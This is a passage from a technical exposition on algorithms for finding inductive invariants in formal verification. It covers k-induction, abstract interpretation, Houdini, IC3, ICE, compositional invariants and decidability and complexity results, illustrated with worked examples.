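| Distributed lock | 2 | 0 | 3 |
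| Lock server | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Paxos | 27 | 20 | 11 |

Across the ten protocols, the number of clauses people had to write fell from 93 to 50. Most of the 50 belong to Paxos and a close variant, which need 20 each. For the other eight protocols, the number fell from 39 to 10. So Kondo removes most of the work where the difficulty comes from the network, and much less where it comes from the protocol's logic. It also saves only a modest amount of proof writing for Paxos. The developer wrote 557 lines for the simple version and then had to revise 220 lines of the draft, compared with writing 856 lines without the tool.

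The researchers used three of the ten protocols, including the lock server and the ring election, to develop the method, so the results for those three are partly a test on familiar material. But Kondo doesn't allow a computer to receive a message and reply to it in one step, so its Paxos proof had to handle a more complicated protocol than the manual proof did.

Working from the simple version can also produce clauses that are too strong. "At least one computer holds the lock" is true when messages arrive instantly and false when the lock can be in transit. Zhang and colleagues give this example and say that none of the safety properties they tried needed such a clause. Kondo also assumes that computers may crash but never send false messages. If a computer can send false messages, a message is no longer reliable evidence about its sender, and clauses of the first type fail.

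A year later, much of the same team tackled the protocol invariants as well, in *Basilisk* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the fact that some step gave each variable its current value. A clause that records which step it was is a *provenance invariant*. In two-phase commit, a participant can appear in the coordinator's list of yes votes only because the coordinator received a yes vote from it, and the participant sent that vote only because its preference was to commit. Tracing the value back from one computer to the other yields the clause relating the coordinator's list to the participants' preferences. In the earlier scheme, a person had to think of that clause.

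Basilisk derives such clauses by analysing the protocol's steps, without Ivy's restrictions on the logic. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 16 protocols. For each one, it found a set of invariants that was enough to prove safety, and proved them inductive with little or no help from a developer.

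## How algorithms search for an invariant

Kondo and Basilisk exploit the way network protocols send and receive messages. More general algorithms accept any system whose initial states, steps and safety property can be written as formulas. They return either an inductive invariant or a run that violates the property, unless they run out of time or memory first.

Most of these algorithms rely on a *SAT solver*, a program that takes a formula over on-off variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. (Related solvers also handle numbers.) To check the step, the solver searches for a state that satisfies I and a step from it to a state that doesn't. If it finds them, they form a counterexample to induction, and if it proves that there are none, the check passes. The algorithms differ in how they choose I and in what they do after a failure.

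### k-induction

The least inventive response to a failed step check is to keep the property as it is and assume more of it. Ordinary induction assumes that one state is safe and has to prove that the next one is. *k-induction* assumes that k consecutive states are safe and has to prove it for the state after them. It needs two checks:

1. The first k states of every run are safe.
2. If k safe states follow one another by allowed steps, every step from the last of them leads to a safe state.

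With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. If the first check fails, the solver has found a real run that violates the property. If only the second check fails, the algorithm raises k by one and tries again.

A small example, simplified from Tinelli (2022), in *Model Checking*, shows how this helps. A counter that can hold 0 to 7 starts at 1 and goes up by 1 at each step, except that 3 is followed by 0. It therefore runs 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on. The property "never above 4" fails the ordinary step check, because 4 leads to 5. But nothing leads to 4, since 3 goes to 0. No two consecutive safe states end in 4, so the property passes with k = 2. "Never above 5" needs k = 3, because 4 and 5 are both safe and lead to 6. (Tinelli counts from 0, so his values of k are one lower.)

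The method fails for every k on the example of the robot on the grid. The property to prove is x² + y² > 9, and the step from (1, 3) to (2, 2) violates it. A counterexample for k = 2 also needs a safe state before (1, 3), and (0, 4) is one. Before that come (−1, 5), (−2, 6), and in general (−j, 4 + j) for any j. These points are all safe, and each leads to the next by a move south-east, but the robot can't reach any of them because their coordinates add up to 4. However large k is, we can start far enough up the diagonal to get k safe states in a row before the robot enters the danger zone.

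Bokor, Shukla and colleagues met the same obstacle in a simplified version of Lamport's Bakery protocol, described in *Strengthened State Transitions for Invariant Verification in Practical Depth-Induction*. Two processes draw numbered tickets to decide which may use a shared resource, and both must never use it at once. Tickets drawn are always at least 1, but the check also covers an unreachable state where process A is waiting with ticket 0. From there, process B can use the resource, leave, and draw ticket 1 again any number of times before A enters while B is still using the resource, so the induction step fails for every k. The proof succeeded once Bokor and colleagues added a condition to the entry rule that the ticket must be above 0. This condition doesn't change real runs, but it supplies the fact about tickets that a stronger invariant would have contained.

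A general remedy for this kind of circling is to require that no state occurs twice in the sequence, as Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck did in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000), one of the first papers on the method. A finite system can't go on forever without repeating a state, so if the property is true, some k is large enough to prove it. The requirement doesn't help with the robot, whose chain never repeats. If the grid had edges, the chain would end at one of them, but k would have to exceed the length of the longest such chain. The proof would therefore get longer as the grid got bigger, while x + y ≥ 5 works for every size.

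Large values of k take a lot of computation, because the solver has to consider k copies of the step relation at once, and ruling out repeats means comparing every pair of states. Sheeran and colleagues were surprised to find that most of the hardware designs they tried needed only small values. k-induction is therefore worth trying early, although it can't express why a state is unreachable.

### Abstract interpretation

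*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, works forward from the initial states. Someone first chooses a limited language for describing sets of states. The algorithm describes the initial states in that language, adds whatever one more step can reach, rounds the result up to something the language can express, and repeats until nothing new appears. Because it only rounds up, the final description includes every reachable state, and no step leads out of it. The description is therefore always an inductive invariant, but it may not be strong enough to prove the property.

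For the robot, suppose the language allows only a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. At the start, x is 0 and y is 5. After one step the robot is at (0, 6) or (1, 4), so x is between 0 and 1 and y is between 4 and 6. These bounds also include (0, 4), which the robot can't reach. After another step, x is between 0 and 2 and y is between 3 and 7. The bounds would keep changing forever, so the algorithm uses a shortcut called *widening*, which drops any bound that keeps changing. Only x ≥ 0 is left. Both moves preserve it, but it also holds at (0, 0), in the middle of the danger zone.

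With bounds on x + y added to the language, the analysis also tracks the sum, which is 5 at the start, between 5 and 6 after one step, and between 5 and 7 after two. Widening drops the upper bound because it keeps rising. This leaves x ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 5, which together describe exactly the reachable states and prove the robot safe.

So the result depends on the language chosen before the algorithm starts. If the language is too limited, the invariant includes unsafe states, and the user can't tell whether the system is really unsafe. A richer language takes more computation. The usual forward calculation also doesn't use the property being checked. Bradley describes earlier work that generated the strongest invariant a language of linear inequalities could express, and remarks that this may be far stronger than the property requires. In that case, the computer spends time deriving true facts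 that the proof doesn't need.

### Houdini

Houdini, which Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino presented in 2001, starts with a list of candidate clauses supplied by a person or a program. The list can include careless guesses. Houdini first deletes every candidate that is false in some initial state. Then it assumes that all the remaining candidates hold before a step and checks whether each still holds afterwards. It deletes those that a step can make false and repeats the check with the shorter list. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining clauses together are inductive.

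Suppose Houdini starts with three candidates for the robot: x ≥ 0, y ≥ 4, and the safety property itself. All three are true at (0, 5). In the first round, y ≥ 4 fails because a move south-east takes y from 4 to 3. The safety property passes, but only because Houdini could assume y ≥ 4. In the second round, Houdini can no longer assume this, so the step from (1, 3) to (2, 2) is no longer ruled out. Houdini therefore deletes the safety property too, leaving only x ≥ 0. If the original list had also contained x + y ≥ 5, it would have passed every round and kept the safety property in the list.

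The order in which Houdini deletes candidates doesn't affect the result. Suppose some group of candidates on the list is inductive. While the whole group is still on the list, Houdini assumes that at least these candidates hold before each step, so they all pass the check. Houdini therefore never deletes any of them, and it always finds the largest inductive set that the list contains, including clauses that pass only together. With n candidates, at most n rounds delete anything.

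This also removes the worst hazard of strengthening by hand, because Houdini always deletes a clause that excludes a reachable state. But Houdini cannot add clauses, so its success depends on the list it is given. For on-off variables, one might try to list every clause of the form "this one is on, or that one is off, or …". Each variable can appear as on, appear as off, or not appear, which gives 3ⁿ clauses for n variables. For 20 variables that is about 3.5 billion, and a hardware design can have thousands of variables.

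### IC3

IC3 generates its clauses as it needs them. Bradley's *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011) introduced the algorithm and likened its strategy to that of a human, "albeit a particularly industrious one". Like the person in the strengthening loop, it adds a new clause in response to each counterexample to induction. Many people call the algorithm PDR, for *property-directed reachability*. According to Roland Meyer's lecture slides on IC3, other researchers proposed that name for the method so that "IC3" could refer to Bradley's program.

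Its central device is a sequence of conditions called *frames*, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on up to a last frame Fₖ. Every state that the system can reach in i steps or fewer satisfies Fᵢ, and usually many other states do too. The algorithm keeps four things true throughout:

- F₀ describes the initial states.
- Any state that satisfies Fᵢ also satisfies Fᵢ₊₁.
- Any state that satisfies Fᵢ is safe.
- Any step from a state that satisfies Fᵢ leads to one that satisfies Fᵢ₊₁.

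This is the chain of conditions used for a plan with a fixed order of steps, except that each condition must also be at least as weak as the one before. If two adjacent frames describe the same set of states, the last rule means that no step leads out of that set. The frame is then an inductive invariant, and the chain is a proof for runs of any length.

The algorithm first confirms that no run violates the property in zero steps or one. It then sets F₁ to the safety property and repeats the following:

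1. Look for a state in the last frame with a step to an unsafe state. If there is none, go to 4.
2. To block a state in frame Fᵢ, look for a predecessor in Fᵢ₋₁. If there is one, try to block that first, one frame earlier. If the trail of predecessors leads back to an initial state, it is a real run that violates the property.
3. If there is no predecessor, the system can't reach the state in i steps. Write a clause that excludes it, then *generalise* the clause by deleting parts of it, as long as it stays true initially and steps from Fᵢ₋₁ preserve it. Add the result to Fᵢ and the frames before it, and go back to 1.
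4. Add a new last frame, again starting as the safety property. Push clauses forward: if every step from Fᵢ leads to a state that satisfies a clause of Fᵢ, add the clause to Fᵢ₊₁. If two adjacent frames are now equal, stop. Otherwise go back to 1.

In step 3, the algorithm may assume that the new clause holds before the system takes a step. This makes the argument inductive, but it also relies on facts known to hold only for a limited number of steps.

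Somenzi and Bradley run the algorithm by hand on a system with two on-off variables, here named a and b:

| State | a | b | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (initial) | off | off | q0 |
| q1 | off | on | q1, q2 |
| q2 | on | on | q3 |
| q3 (unsafe) | on | off | q3 |

The system never leaves q0, so it is obviously safe. The property "not q3" still fails the step check, because q2 leads to q3. The run can go like this:

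- F₀ contains q0, and F₁ contains the three safe states q0, q1 and q2. The state q2 is in F₁ and leads to q3. Nothing in F₀ leads to q2, so the algorithm can block it.
- The clause that excludes only q2 is "a is off or b is off". Either half would do by itself, since both are true in q0 and q0 leads only to itself. Suppose the algorithm keeps "a is off". F₁ now contains q0 and q1, and neither leads to q3.
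- The algorithm adds F₂, which contains q0, q1 and q2. It tries to push "a is off" forward and fails, because q1 is in F₁ and leads to q2, where a is on.
- The state q2 is now a problem in F₂, and this time it has a predecessor, q1, in F₁. The algorithm turns to q1.
- Nothing leads to q1 except q1 itself, and q1 isn't initial. The clause that excludes it is "a is on or b is off". "a is on" is false at the start, so the only possible shortening is "b is off". The algorithm adds this to F₁ and F₂.
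- Both frames now contain only q0. They are equal, so the algorithm stops with an inductive invariant.

If the algorithm had kept "b is off" the first time, it would have finished almost at once. Generalising poorly slows the algorithm down, but it can't produce a false proof.

The clause "a is off" was true for one step from anything in F₀, but the algorithm could not show that it lasted longer. Bradley and Zohar Manna's earlier algorithm rejected such clauses, because it accepted only those that would hold forever, given the property and the clauses already found. Often no acceptable clause excluded the troublesome state, so the algorithm had to exclude that state alone, as in the crudest version of the strengthening loop. With frames, if the property is true, there is always some number of steps for which a useful clause holds. Clauses that depend on each other can also move forward together,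 because the check at each frame assumes everything in that frame. Bradley had this case particularly in mind, because the one-at-a-time method had failed on it.

When the property is false, the predecessors that the algorithm finds form a run that violates it. In Somenzi and Bradley's second example, each step shifts three on-off values one place along a row and puts either value in the empty place. All three start off, and the property is that they are never all on. Working backwards from 111, the algorithm finds 011, then 001, then the initial state 000. It also adds to F₁ the clause that the middle value is off. The clause is true after one step but can be false after two. This causes no error because the clause is never added to a later frame.

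Generalisation saves most of the work. In a system with 100 on-off variables, a clause with all 100 excludes one state, while a clause with only three excludes an eighth of all states. Each question to the solver is also small because it involves only one step. Somenzi and Bradley report that the solver answers hundreds to thousands of such questions per second, whereas k-induction gives it one formula that grows with k. Meyer notes that IC3 took third place against mature tools in the 2010 hardware model-checking competition, and that by 2012 all the tools were based on it.

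IC3 can need a huge number of clauses to express a simple invariant. For example, suppose a system has 20 switches, all off at the start, and each step flips any two of them. The property to prove is that there is never exactly one switch on. It is true because the number of switches that are on is always even. The only inductive invariant that proves it is "an even number of switches are on", because the system can reach every even arrangement, and from every odd one it can get to a single switch on. A clause that leaves out any switch would exclude even arrangements along with odd ones, so each clause has to mention all 20 switches and excludes just one state. IC3 therefore needs 524,288 clauses. A person, or a language model that suggests clauses to IC3, could propose "even", but the basic algorithm has no way to write that as a single condition.

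### ICE: learning from examples

Another family of algorithms treats the search as a machine-learning problem. In *ICE*, which Pranav Garg and colleagues published in 2014, a program called the learner proposes a complete candidate invariant. A second program, the teacher, tests the candidate against the three conditions of the induction rule and returns an example if one fails. The learner must then propose a candidate consistent with all the examples so far. Because the learner doesn't need access to the system itself, it can be almost any program that fits a rule to data, such as one that builds decision trees.

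The teacher returns a different kind of example depending on which condition fails. If the candidate leaves out an initial state, the teacher returns that state as a *positive* example, which the invariant must include. If the candidate includes an unsafe state, the teacher returns it as a *negative* example, which the invariant must exclude. If the step check fails, the teacher returns an *implication* example, a pair of states (s, t) where the system can step from s to t but the candidate includes only s.

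The pair is ambiguous because the learner can repair the candidate by either adding t or removing s. The correct choice depends on whether s is reachable and whether t can lead to an unsafe state, and the step check doesn't determine either. The pair shows only that an invariant that includes s must also include t. If s is a positive example, the learner must therefore include t, and if t is a negative example, it must exclude s. Otherwise the learner may include both, exclude both, or include only t.

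Suppose the learner can propose any straight-line boundary on the robot's grid, and begins with y ≥ 4. This region includes the start and excludes the whole danger zone, but a move south-east from (0, 4) to (1, 3) leaves it. The teacher returns that pair, and the learner includes both points by proposing x + y ≥ 4. The step check now passes, but the candidate includes (2, 2), which the teacher returns as a negative example. The learner then excludes all three points instead by proposing x + y ≥ 5, which passes every check.

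The learner could revise its answer only because the teacher had not labelled (1, 3) as positive or negative. An older style of learning allows only positive and negative examples, so the teacher would have had to guess. If it had labelled (1, 3) positive, no correct answer would have been left, because (1, 3) leads directly to (2, 2). Garg and colleagues designed implication examples to avoid this problem.

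Like abstract interpretation and Houdini, ICE is limited by the language it uses to express candidates. For example, a learner that can draw only horizontal and vertical boundaries can't express x + y ≥ 5. ICE's checks are also more limited than IC3's. The teacher tests whether a candidate that holds before a step also holds after it, while IC3 can assume one condition before the step and test a different one after it. For some systems, this difference provably matters.

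### Local invariants for components

All these algorithms slow down or fail on large systems. Dardik and Kang (2025) argue in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that much of the trouble comes from the step check. Every step of the whole system must preserve every clause. A clause about one computer may therefore need qualifications about messages in transit and what other computers have decided, and every step must preserve these qualifications too.

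In two-phase commit, a participant may abort on its own only until it tells the coordinator that it is prepared. An invariant for the whole system expresses this with a clause stating that if the coordinator is undecided and a "prepared" message from a participant exists, that participant is in the prepared state. This clause refers to the coordinator, the network and the participant. It must mention the coordinator because the participant leaves the prepared state after a decision to commit or abort. For the participant alone, it is enough to say that once it has sent a "prepared" message, it is no longer in its initial working state.

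Dardik and Kang split a system into components that have their own variables and share only certain steps, such as sending and receiving a message. Each component gets a *contract*, which consists of an assumption A about the rest of the system and a guarantee that the component must provide in return. The search then looks for a *local invariant* I for each component. If Nextᶜ is the component's own step relation, the step check becomes:

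I ∧ A ∧ Nextᶜ ∧ A′ ⇒ I′

The contracts form a one-way chain, so no component's proof depends on itself. The coordinator assumes nothing, and guarantees that it sends a commit message only after receiving a message from every participant, and never sends both commit and abort. The network assumes this and guarantees the corresponding facts about the messages participants receive. The participants assume those facts and guarantee that no participant commits while another aborts.

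Joining all the local invariants with "and" gives an invariant that is inductive for the whole system. A step of one component can't change another's variables, so it can't falsify clauses about them. The step also preserves the component's own clauses as long as that component's assumption holds, which the local invariants earlier in the chain ensure. The assumptions refer to past events, such as whether a participant has ever sent a message, so the proof needs extra variables to record them.

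For two-phase commit, Dardik and Kang used the same automatic tool, Endive, to search for a global invariant and for three local ones. The global search took 34.8 seconds. The local searches took 6.1 seconds for the coordinator, 15.4 for the participants and 30.4 for the network. They take 30.4 seconds if run in parallel, about an eighth less than the global search, but 52 seconds if run one after another, about 50% longer. So the gain in speed is small and requires parallel computing. The benefit to the finished proof is clearer for the participants. Their local invariant has five clauses and an eight-step proof, compared with ten clauses and 107 steps for the whole system.

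The second test was a version of Raft that the database company MongoDB uses. Endive could not find a global invariant for it, so Dardik and Kang wrote one by hand. They then split the protocol into three components:

| Part of the protocol | Endive's search | Clauses | Proof steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole protocol | Failed | 17 | 1,686 |
| Record of committed entries | 19.8 seconds | 2 | 61 |
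| Servers' logs | Failed | 9 | 123 |
| Leaders and terms of office | Failed | 7 | 188 |

Endive found a local invariant only for the smallest component, and people wrote the other two. The three local invariants have 18 clauses in total, so splitting did not reduce the number of clauses. But the three proofs together have 372 steps, less than a quarter of the global proof, because the individual clauses are simpler. For example, one clause in the global invariant requires that if a follower's latest log entry comes from its current term, then some leader in the same term has a log at least as long and as recent, or some leader has a later term, or there is no leader. The log component does not need this clause because its contract provides the assumptions it needs about leaders.

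Dardik and Kang also divided the systems into components and wrote all the assumptions between them by hand. For the Raft protocol, one assumption was that each term has at most one leader, which is central to why Raft works. The search on the log component started with this fact, which an algorithm searching for the global invariant would have had to find.

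## What is proved about the difficulty

Every algorithm described so far fails or takes too long on some systems. Better algorithms might fix this, or the problem itself might be hard. Much has been proved about how hard the problem is, and the results depend on the exact question the algorithm has to answer.

### Three questions

Padon, Immerman and colleagues, in *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants*, separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

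1. Is the system safe?
2. Can a given language express an inductive invariant that proves it safe?
3. Is this particular candidate such an invariant?

They use a short loop, much like Bradley's first program, to show how the first two questions differ. It starts with x = 1 and y = 2, and each pass adds y to x and then 1 to y. To prove that x > 0, an invariant needs a clause about y, such as y > 0. A language that can mention only x contains no suitable invariant, even though the property is true. A "yes" to the second question implies a "yes" to the first, but a "no" doesn't mean that the system is unsafe. Search algorithms always work in some language, so they try to answer the second question.

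The third question is much easier than the second. In a system with 100 on-off variables, a candidate that fails the step check has a counterexample to induction, which is a pair of states, 200 values in all, that anyone can check quickly. Finding the pair can be hard, but it takes only one search through pairs of states, which SAT solvers often do well. Finding an invariant means searching through candidates, and testing each candidate takes another search through pairs of states. There are also far more candidates than states, since any set of the 2¹⁰⁰ states could be the invariant.

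### Where no algorithm can always answer

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. For a system with finitely many states, all three questions are decidable, because an algorithm can try every possibility. Systems with whole numbers or lists of any length have infinitely many states, and there the three questions come apart:

| System and language for invariants | Is the candidate inductive? | Does an invariant exist? | Is the system safe? |
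|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, linear conditions | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Linked lists, statements about all elements | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Linked lists, also statements that some element exists | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The first row comes from *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (Shoham, 2018). A linear condition can add variables, multiply them by fixed numbers, compare the results, and join comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but it can't multiply one variable by another.

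Her example is a program that takes a positive number x and runs two loops. The first adds x to y₁, x times, and the second adds x to y₂, 2x times. The property to prove is that y₂ = 2y₁ at the end, which is true because y₁ is then x² and y₂ is 2x². The property and every operation in the program are linear, but no linear inductive invariant proves the property.

This follows from the states reached when the first loop ends, where y₁ = x². An invariant has to include such a state for every x. A linear condition describes a finite number of regions, and each region contains every whole-number point on the line between any two of its points. Since there are infinitely many even values of x, two of them must fall in the same region. If they are x = 2 with y₁ = 4, and x = 4 with y₁ = 16, the region also contains the midpoint, x = 3 with y₁ = 10 and six passes of the second loop to go. After those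 passes y₂ is 18, but 2y₁ is 20. The condition therefore includes a state that leads to a violation, so it can't be an inductive invariant. Any other pair of even values leads to the same failure.

A language with multiplication could express the missing fact, that y₁ equals x times the number of passes so far. But no algorithm can decide the step check for every candidate invariant in that language.

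Shoham then runs an arbitrary second program alongside this one and stops both when the second program finishes. If it finishes after k steps, a linear invariant exists. For x up to k, only finitely many states are reachable, and the invariant can list them. For larger x, both programs stop during the first loop, where y₁ is t times x after t passes. This condition is linear because t is one of the fixed numbers up to k. If the second program never finishes, the argument about midpoints applies again and there is no linear invariant. So an algorithm that could always tell whether a linear invariant exists could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The combined program is safe in both cases, so the difficulty doesn't come from deciding whether it is safe.

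Padon and colleagues found a language for which the second question is decidable even though safety is not. It covers programs that manipulate linked lists, and its invariants are statements about all elements, such as "no element of this list is also in that one". Their algorithm is a version of the strengthening loop. Whenever the check fails, it adds the weakest condition in the language that excludes the state where the counterexample begins. That condition also excludes every larger state that contains this one. Joseph Kruskal's theorem about trees implies that in any infinite sequence of linked-list states, some state contains an earlier one. If the loop ran forever, it would therefore reach a state that it had already excluded, which is impossible. So the loop always stops, either because it has found an invariant or because it has excluded an initial state. In the second case, the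 language has no suitable invariant.

In the worst case, the time this takes grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Decidability is also easily lost. Padon and colleagues prove that the question becomes undecidable if the system has a relation that can link any element to any other. States can then contain rings, and no ring contains a smaller one, so the loop could exclude rings of three elements, then four, then five, without end. The question also becomes undecidable for linked lists if invariants may say that some element exists.

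Both of those proofs use a relative of the counter that adds two. The system stores a number as the length of a list and changes it by 2 at each step, and the number must never equal 1. Proving safety requires the fact that the length is even, which the language can't express. An arbitrary program runs alongside, as in Shoham's argument, and a suitable invariant exists only if that program finishes, in which case the invariant can list the finitely many reachable cases. The step check remains decidable, as it is in Ivy, but no tool can always determine whether a suitable invariant exists.

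*Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (Ranzato, 2020) generalised this algorithm and derived decision procedures for two simpler languages from program analysis. One records which variables have a constant value, and the other records linear equations between variables, joined only by "and".

### Short invariants and the class Σ₂ᵖ

For finite systems, the question is how long the search takes. In *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2020) study the search for an invariant of *polynomial length* in systems of on-off variables. The number of clauses in such an invariant is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of variables n, such as n or n². The limit is reasonable because nobody can use an invariant that is too long to write down.

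They prove that deciding whether such an invariant exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma-two-p"). Problems in this class have the form "is there an A such that, for every B, some quickly checked condition holds?" In this case, A is the invariant and B is any pair of states that might be a counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it, because every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. Checking a candidate invariant involves only the "for every B" part, so one call to a SAT solver is enough. Most theorists believe that no reasonable number of solver calls is enough to solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has proved this.

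The difficulty also depends on the language in which invariants can be written. If every clause has to be a single variable or its negation, Houdini finds an invariant, or shows that there is none, with a polynomial number of solver calls. If invariants can have any length, one exists exactly when the system is safe. Feldman and colleagues credit Shuvendu Lahiri and Shaz Qadeer with the proof that deciding this is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may need exponential time. Theorists believe that PSPACE contains problems harder than any in Σ₂ᵖ.

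The proof of completeness turns a puzzle into a system. Think of y as a key and x as a door, and suppose that a formula specifies which keys open which doors. The puzzle is whether there is a master key, meaning a y that opens every x. If k on-off variables describe the key and another k describe the door, there are 2ᵏ keys and 2ᵏ doors. The system tries the first key on each door in turn, one door per step, then the second key, and so on. It also has three more variables:

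- a is on if the current key has failed to open some door.
- b stays on until some key has opened every door.
- e, for "error", comes on if the system runs out of keys while b is still on.

The property is that e never comes on, so the system is safe exactly when there is a master key. Let v be the first master key. Then this is an inductive invariant: e is off; if b is on, the current key is v or an earlier one; and if a and b are both on, the current key is earlier than v. The invariant is short, with at most 2k + 1 clauses, and easy to check, but it contains the solution to the puzzle.

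### What one-step queries can find out

IC3, ICE and many related algorithms use the step relation only through queries. For two chosen conditions P and Q, they check, usually with a SAT solver, whether every step from a state that satisfies P leads to one that satisfies Q. If not, they can get a counterexample step. Feldman and colleagues call this a *Hoare query*, after Hoare's notation. They prove that on the master-key systems any algorithm limited to such queries needs at least 2ᵏ of them in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power between queries and conditions of any length.

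The proof uses an opponent who answers the queries without deciding in advance which keys open which doors. He answers "no" whenever this is consistent with his earlier answers. A "no" needs only one step as a counterexample, and one step tries only one key on one door, so each "no" fixes the result for at most one pair. He answers "yes" only when every system that fits the earlier answers would give the same reply, so a "yes" adds no information.

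After fewer than 2ᵏ queries, at least one key has no fixed result for any door, so it could still be a master key. But every key has at least one door without a fixed result, so it is also possible that every key fails on some door. The same answers therefore fit both a safe system with a short invariant and an unsafe system with none, and any conclusion the algorithm draws is wrong for one of them.

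With k = 40, the system has 83 variables. If the system is safe, it has an invariant of at most 81 clauses, and one query is enough to check that no step leads out of that invariant. An algorithm that must determine whether such an invariant exists may need 2⁴⁰ queries, about 1.1 trillion.

Feldman and colleagues find this surprising, because one might hope that a clever algorithm could halve the number of remaining candidates with each query. In this example, each clause is true unless certain variables are all on. There are at most 2⁶⁷²³ lists of 81 such clauses, so halving would take only about 6,700 queries. The proof shows that no choice of queries can guarantee that kind of progress. The number of queries needed is still exponential even if each one covers a polynomial number of steps.

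Practitioners commonly say that an algorithm's success depends mainly on how it generalises from one bad state to a clause. The theorem means that no generalisation rule works efficiently on every system if it has only the answers to a polynomial number of queries. More computing power doesn't help, because those answers don't give enough information about the system. But if someone already knows a short invariant, she can supply one of its clauses each time a state has to be excluded, and the loop finishes after a polynomial number of rounds.

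### A number whose bit order varies

The master-key systems are designed to be hard, but Feldman and colleagues also give an example where generalising works very well. A number is stored in n bits, x₁ to xₙ. It starts at 0, and each step adds some even number to it, wrapping round if the result is too large. The property is that the bits are never all 1, which is true because the number is always even and so its last bit is always 0.

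However, the order of the bits can vary. Another n variables, c₁ to cₙ, specify which bit comes last. Exactly one of them is on, and it never changes. If cᵢ is on, xᵢ is the last bit. For each i, an inductive invariant needs the clause "if cᵢ is on, then xᵢ is 0".

An algorithm that excludes one state at a time has to exclude every odd number under every ordering, because a single step from any odd number can make all the bits 1. There are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ such states, which is more than 10 million when n is 20.

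Now let the algorithm generalise. With three bits, suppose it has to exclude the state where c₁ is on, x₁ and x₂ are 1, and x₃ is 0. It deletes one detail at a time and keeps the deletion if the system can't reach any state that matches the remaining description in one step or fewer from the start. The values of x₂ and x₃ can go, because x₁ is the last digit and the number is odd whatever the other bits are. The facts that c₂ and c₃ are off can go too. If the algorithm now deleted "x₁ is 1" or "c₁ is on", reachable states would match, so it keeps both. The clause it adds is "if c₁ is on, then x₁ is 0", which excludes half of all the states with that ordering. Two more clauses complete the invariant. For n bits the number of queries grows only as n², so 20 bits take hundreds of queries instead of millions. (The 20 switches were harder for IC3 because their evenness depended on every switch,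 not on one bit.)

This simple algorithm checks only one step ahead from the start. It works here because every reachable state is within one step of the start. In other systems it might exclude a state that takes two steps to reach, a mistake that IC3's frames prevent.

Each of these queries tests one possible clause, using two different conditions, where P describes the initial states and Q is the clause. ICE can test only complete candidates. Feldman and colleagues study a family of systems that includes examples like this one, where the step relation contains every step that the invariant allows. They prove that the simple algorithm needs a polynomial number of queries for these systems, while any algorithm that tests only complete candidates needs exponentially many.

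The argument starts with a safe master-key system and adds every step that its invariant allows. Any step that was a counterexample to a candidate still is one. Someone who supplies counterexamples can therefore keep using the old ones, and an algorithm that sees nothing else can't tell the enlarged system from the original. So it has just as much trouble with the enlarged system, even though every state in the invariant is now reachable from an initial state in one step. An algorithm with richer queries can use this to settle one of ICE's ambiguous pairs (s, t), by checking whether an initial state leads directly to s.

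This result assumes that the algorithm gets the least helpful counterexamples possible. It doesn't mean that IC3 is faster than ICE on every system.

### Conditions that make the search efficient

In *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (2021), Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues look for conditions under which an algorithm is guaranteed to succeed quickly. Their *fence condition* concerns the states just outside an invariant, which changing one variable would bring inside. It requires that each of these states can reach an unsafe state within k steps.

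The example has n on-off variables, all on at the start. Some of them, including the first, are marked. A step can move an "off" from one marked variable to another, turn on two marked variables that are off, or set the unmarked variables to anything. In the unsafe state, the first variable is off and all the others are on. "All marked variables are on" is an inductive invariant, and the states just outside it have exactly one marked variable off. From any of these, the system can reach the unsafe state within two steps by moving the "off" to the first variable and turning all the unmarked ones on. The fence condition therefore holds with k = 2.

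The algorithm starts with the initial states and gradually adds more. It generalises by deleting details from the description of a state, as long as none of the states this adds can reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This check alone could miss a state that reaches an unsafe one only later. The fence prevents this, because the first state outside the invariant that the algorithm tried to add would lie just outside it, and the check would reject it. The algorithm doesn't need to know the invariant, as long as one with a fence exists.

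The fence guarantees that the algorithm succeeds but not that it is fast. To guarantee speed, Feldman and colleagues also require the invariant to have a simple form, such as "all the variables in this group are on, or all those in that group are", with no variable required to be off. The algorithm then takes at most as many rounds as there are groups, which is one in the example. A more elaborate algorithm allows a fixed number of groups to include variables that must be off.

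Feldman and Shoham (2022), in *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory*, removed the restriction on variables being off. They use the mirror image of the fence condition: the system can reach every state just inside the invariant within a fixed number of steps from the start. The number of solver calls is then polynomial in the number of variables and in the invariant's length in each of two forms, clauses joined by "and" and groups joined by "or". This covers every invariant that a small decision tree can express. For a tree with 10 leaves and a system with 100 variables, the bound is about a million calls, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ states.

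Small changes to a program can destroy the fence. Suppose someone tries to help the proof in the example by adding a variable that records whether an odd or even number of marked variables are on. No step changes this record, and the unsafe state now counts as unsafe only if the record is correct. "All marked variables are on" is still an inductive invariant. But a state with one marked variable off and an incorrect record can never become unsafe, so the fence has a gap however large k is. The algorithm may still find an invariant, but the guarantee no longer holds. Feldman and colleagues say that this matches practice, where adding a variable can have unpredictable effects on the search.

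### Reading the system's description

All the lower bounds concern the worst case. They show that every algorithm of a certain kind performs poorly on some systems, but they don't show that people build such systems. Tools based on IC3 verify many real hardware designs, and in 2020 Feldman and colleagues set out to explain why.

The bound on queries also applies only to algorithms that treat the step relation as a black box. It depends on the number of variables, not on the length of the system's description. An algorithm that can read the description of a master-key system may see immediately that some key opens every door. The bound doesn't limit abstract interpretation, Basilisk, or a language model that reads a program's source code, because they all work from the description.

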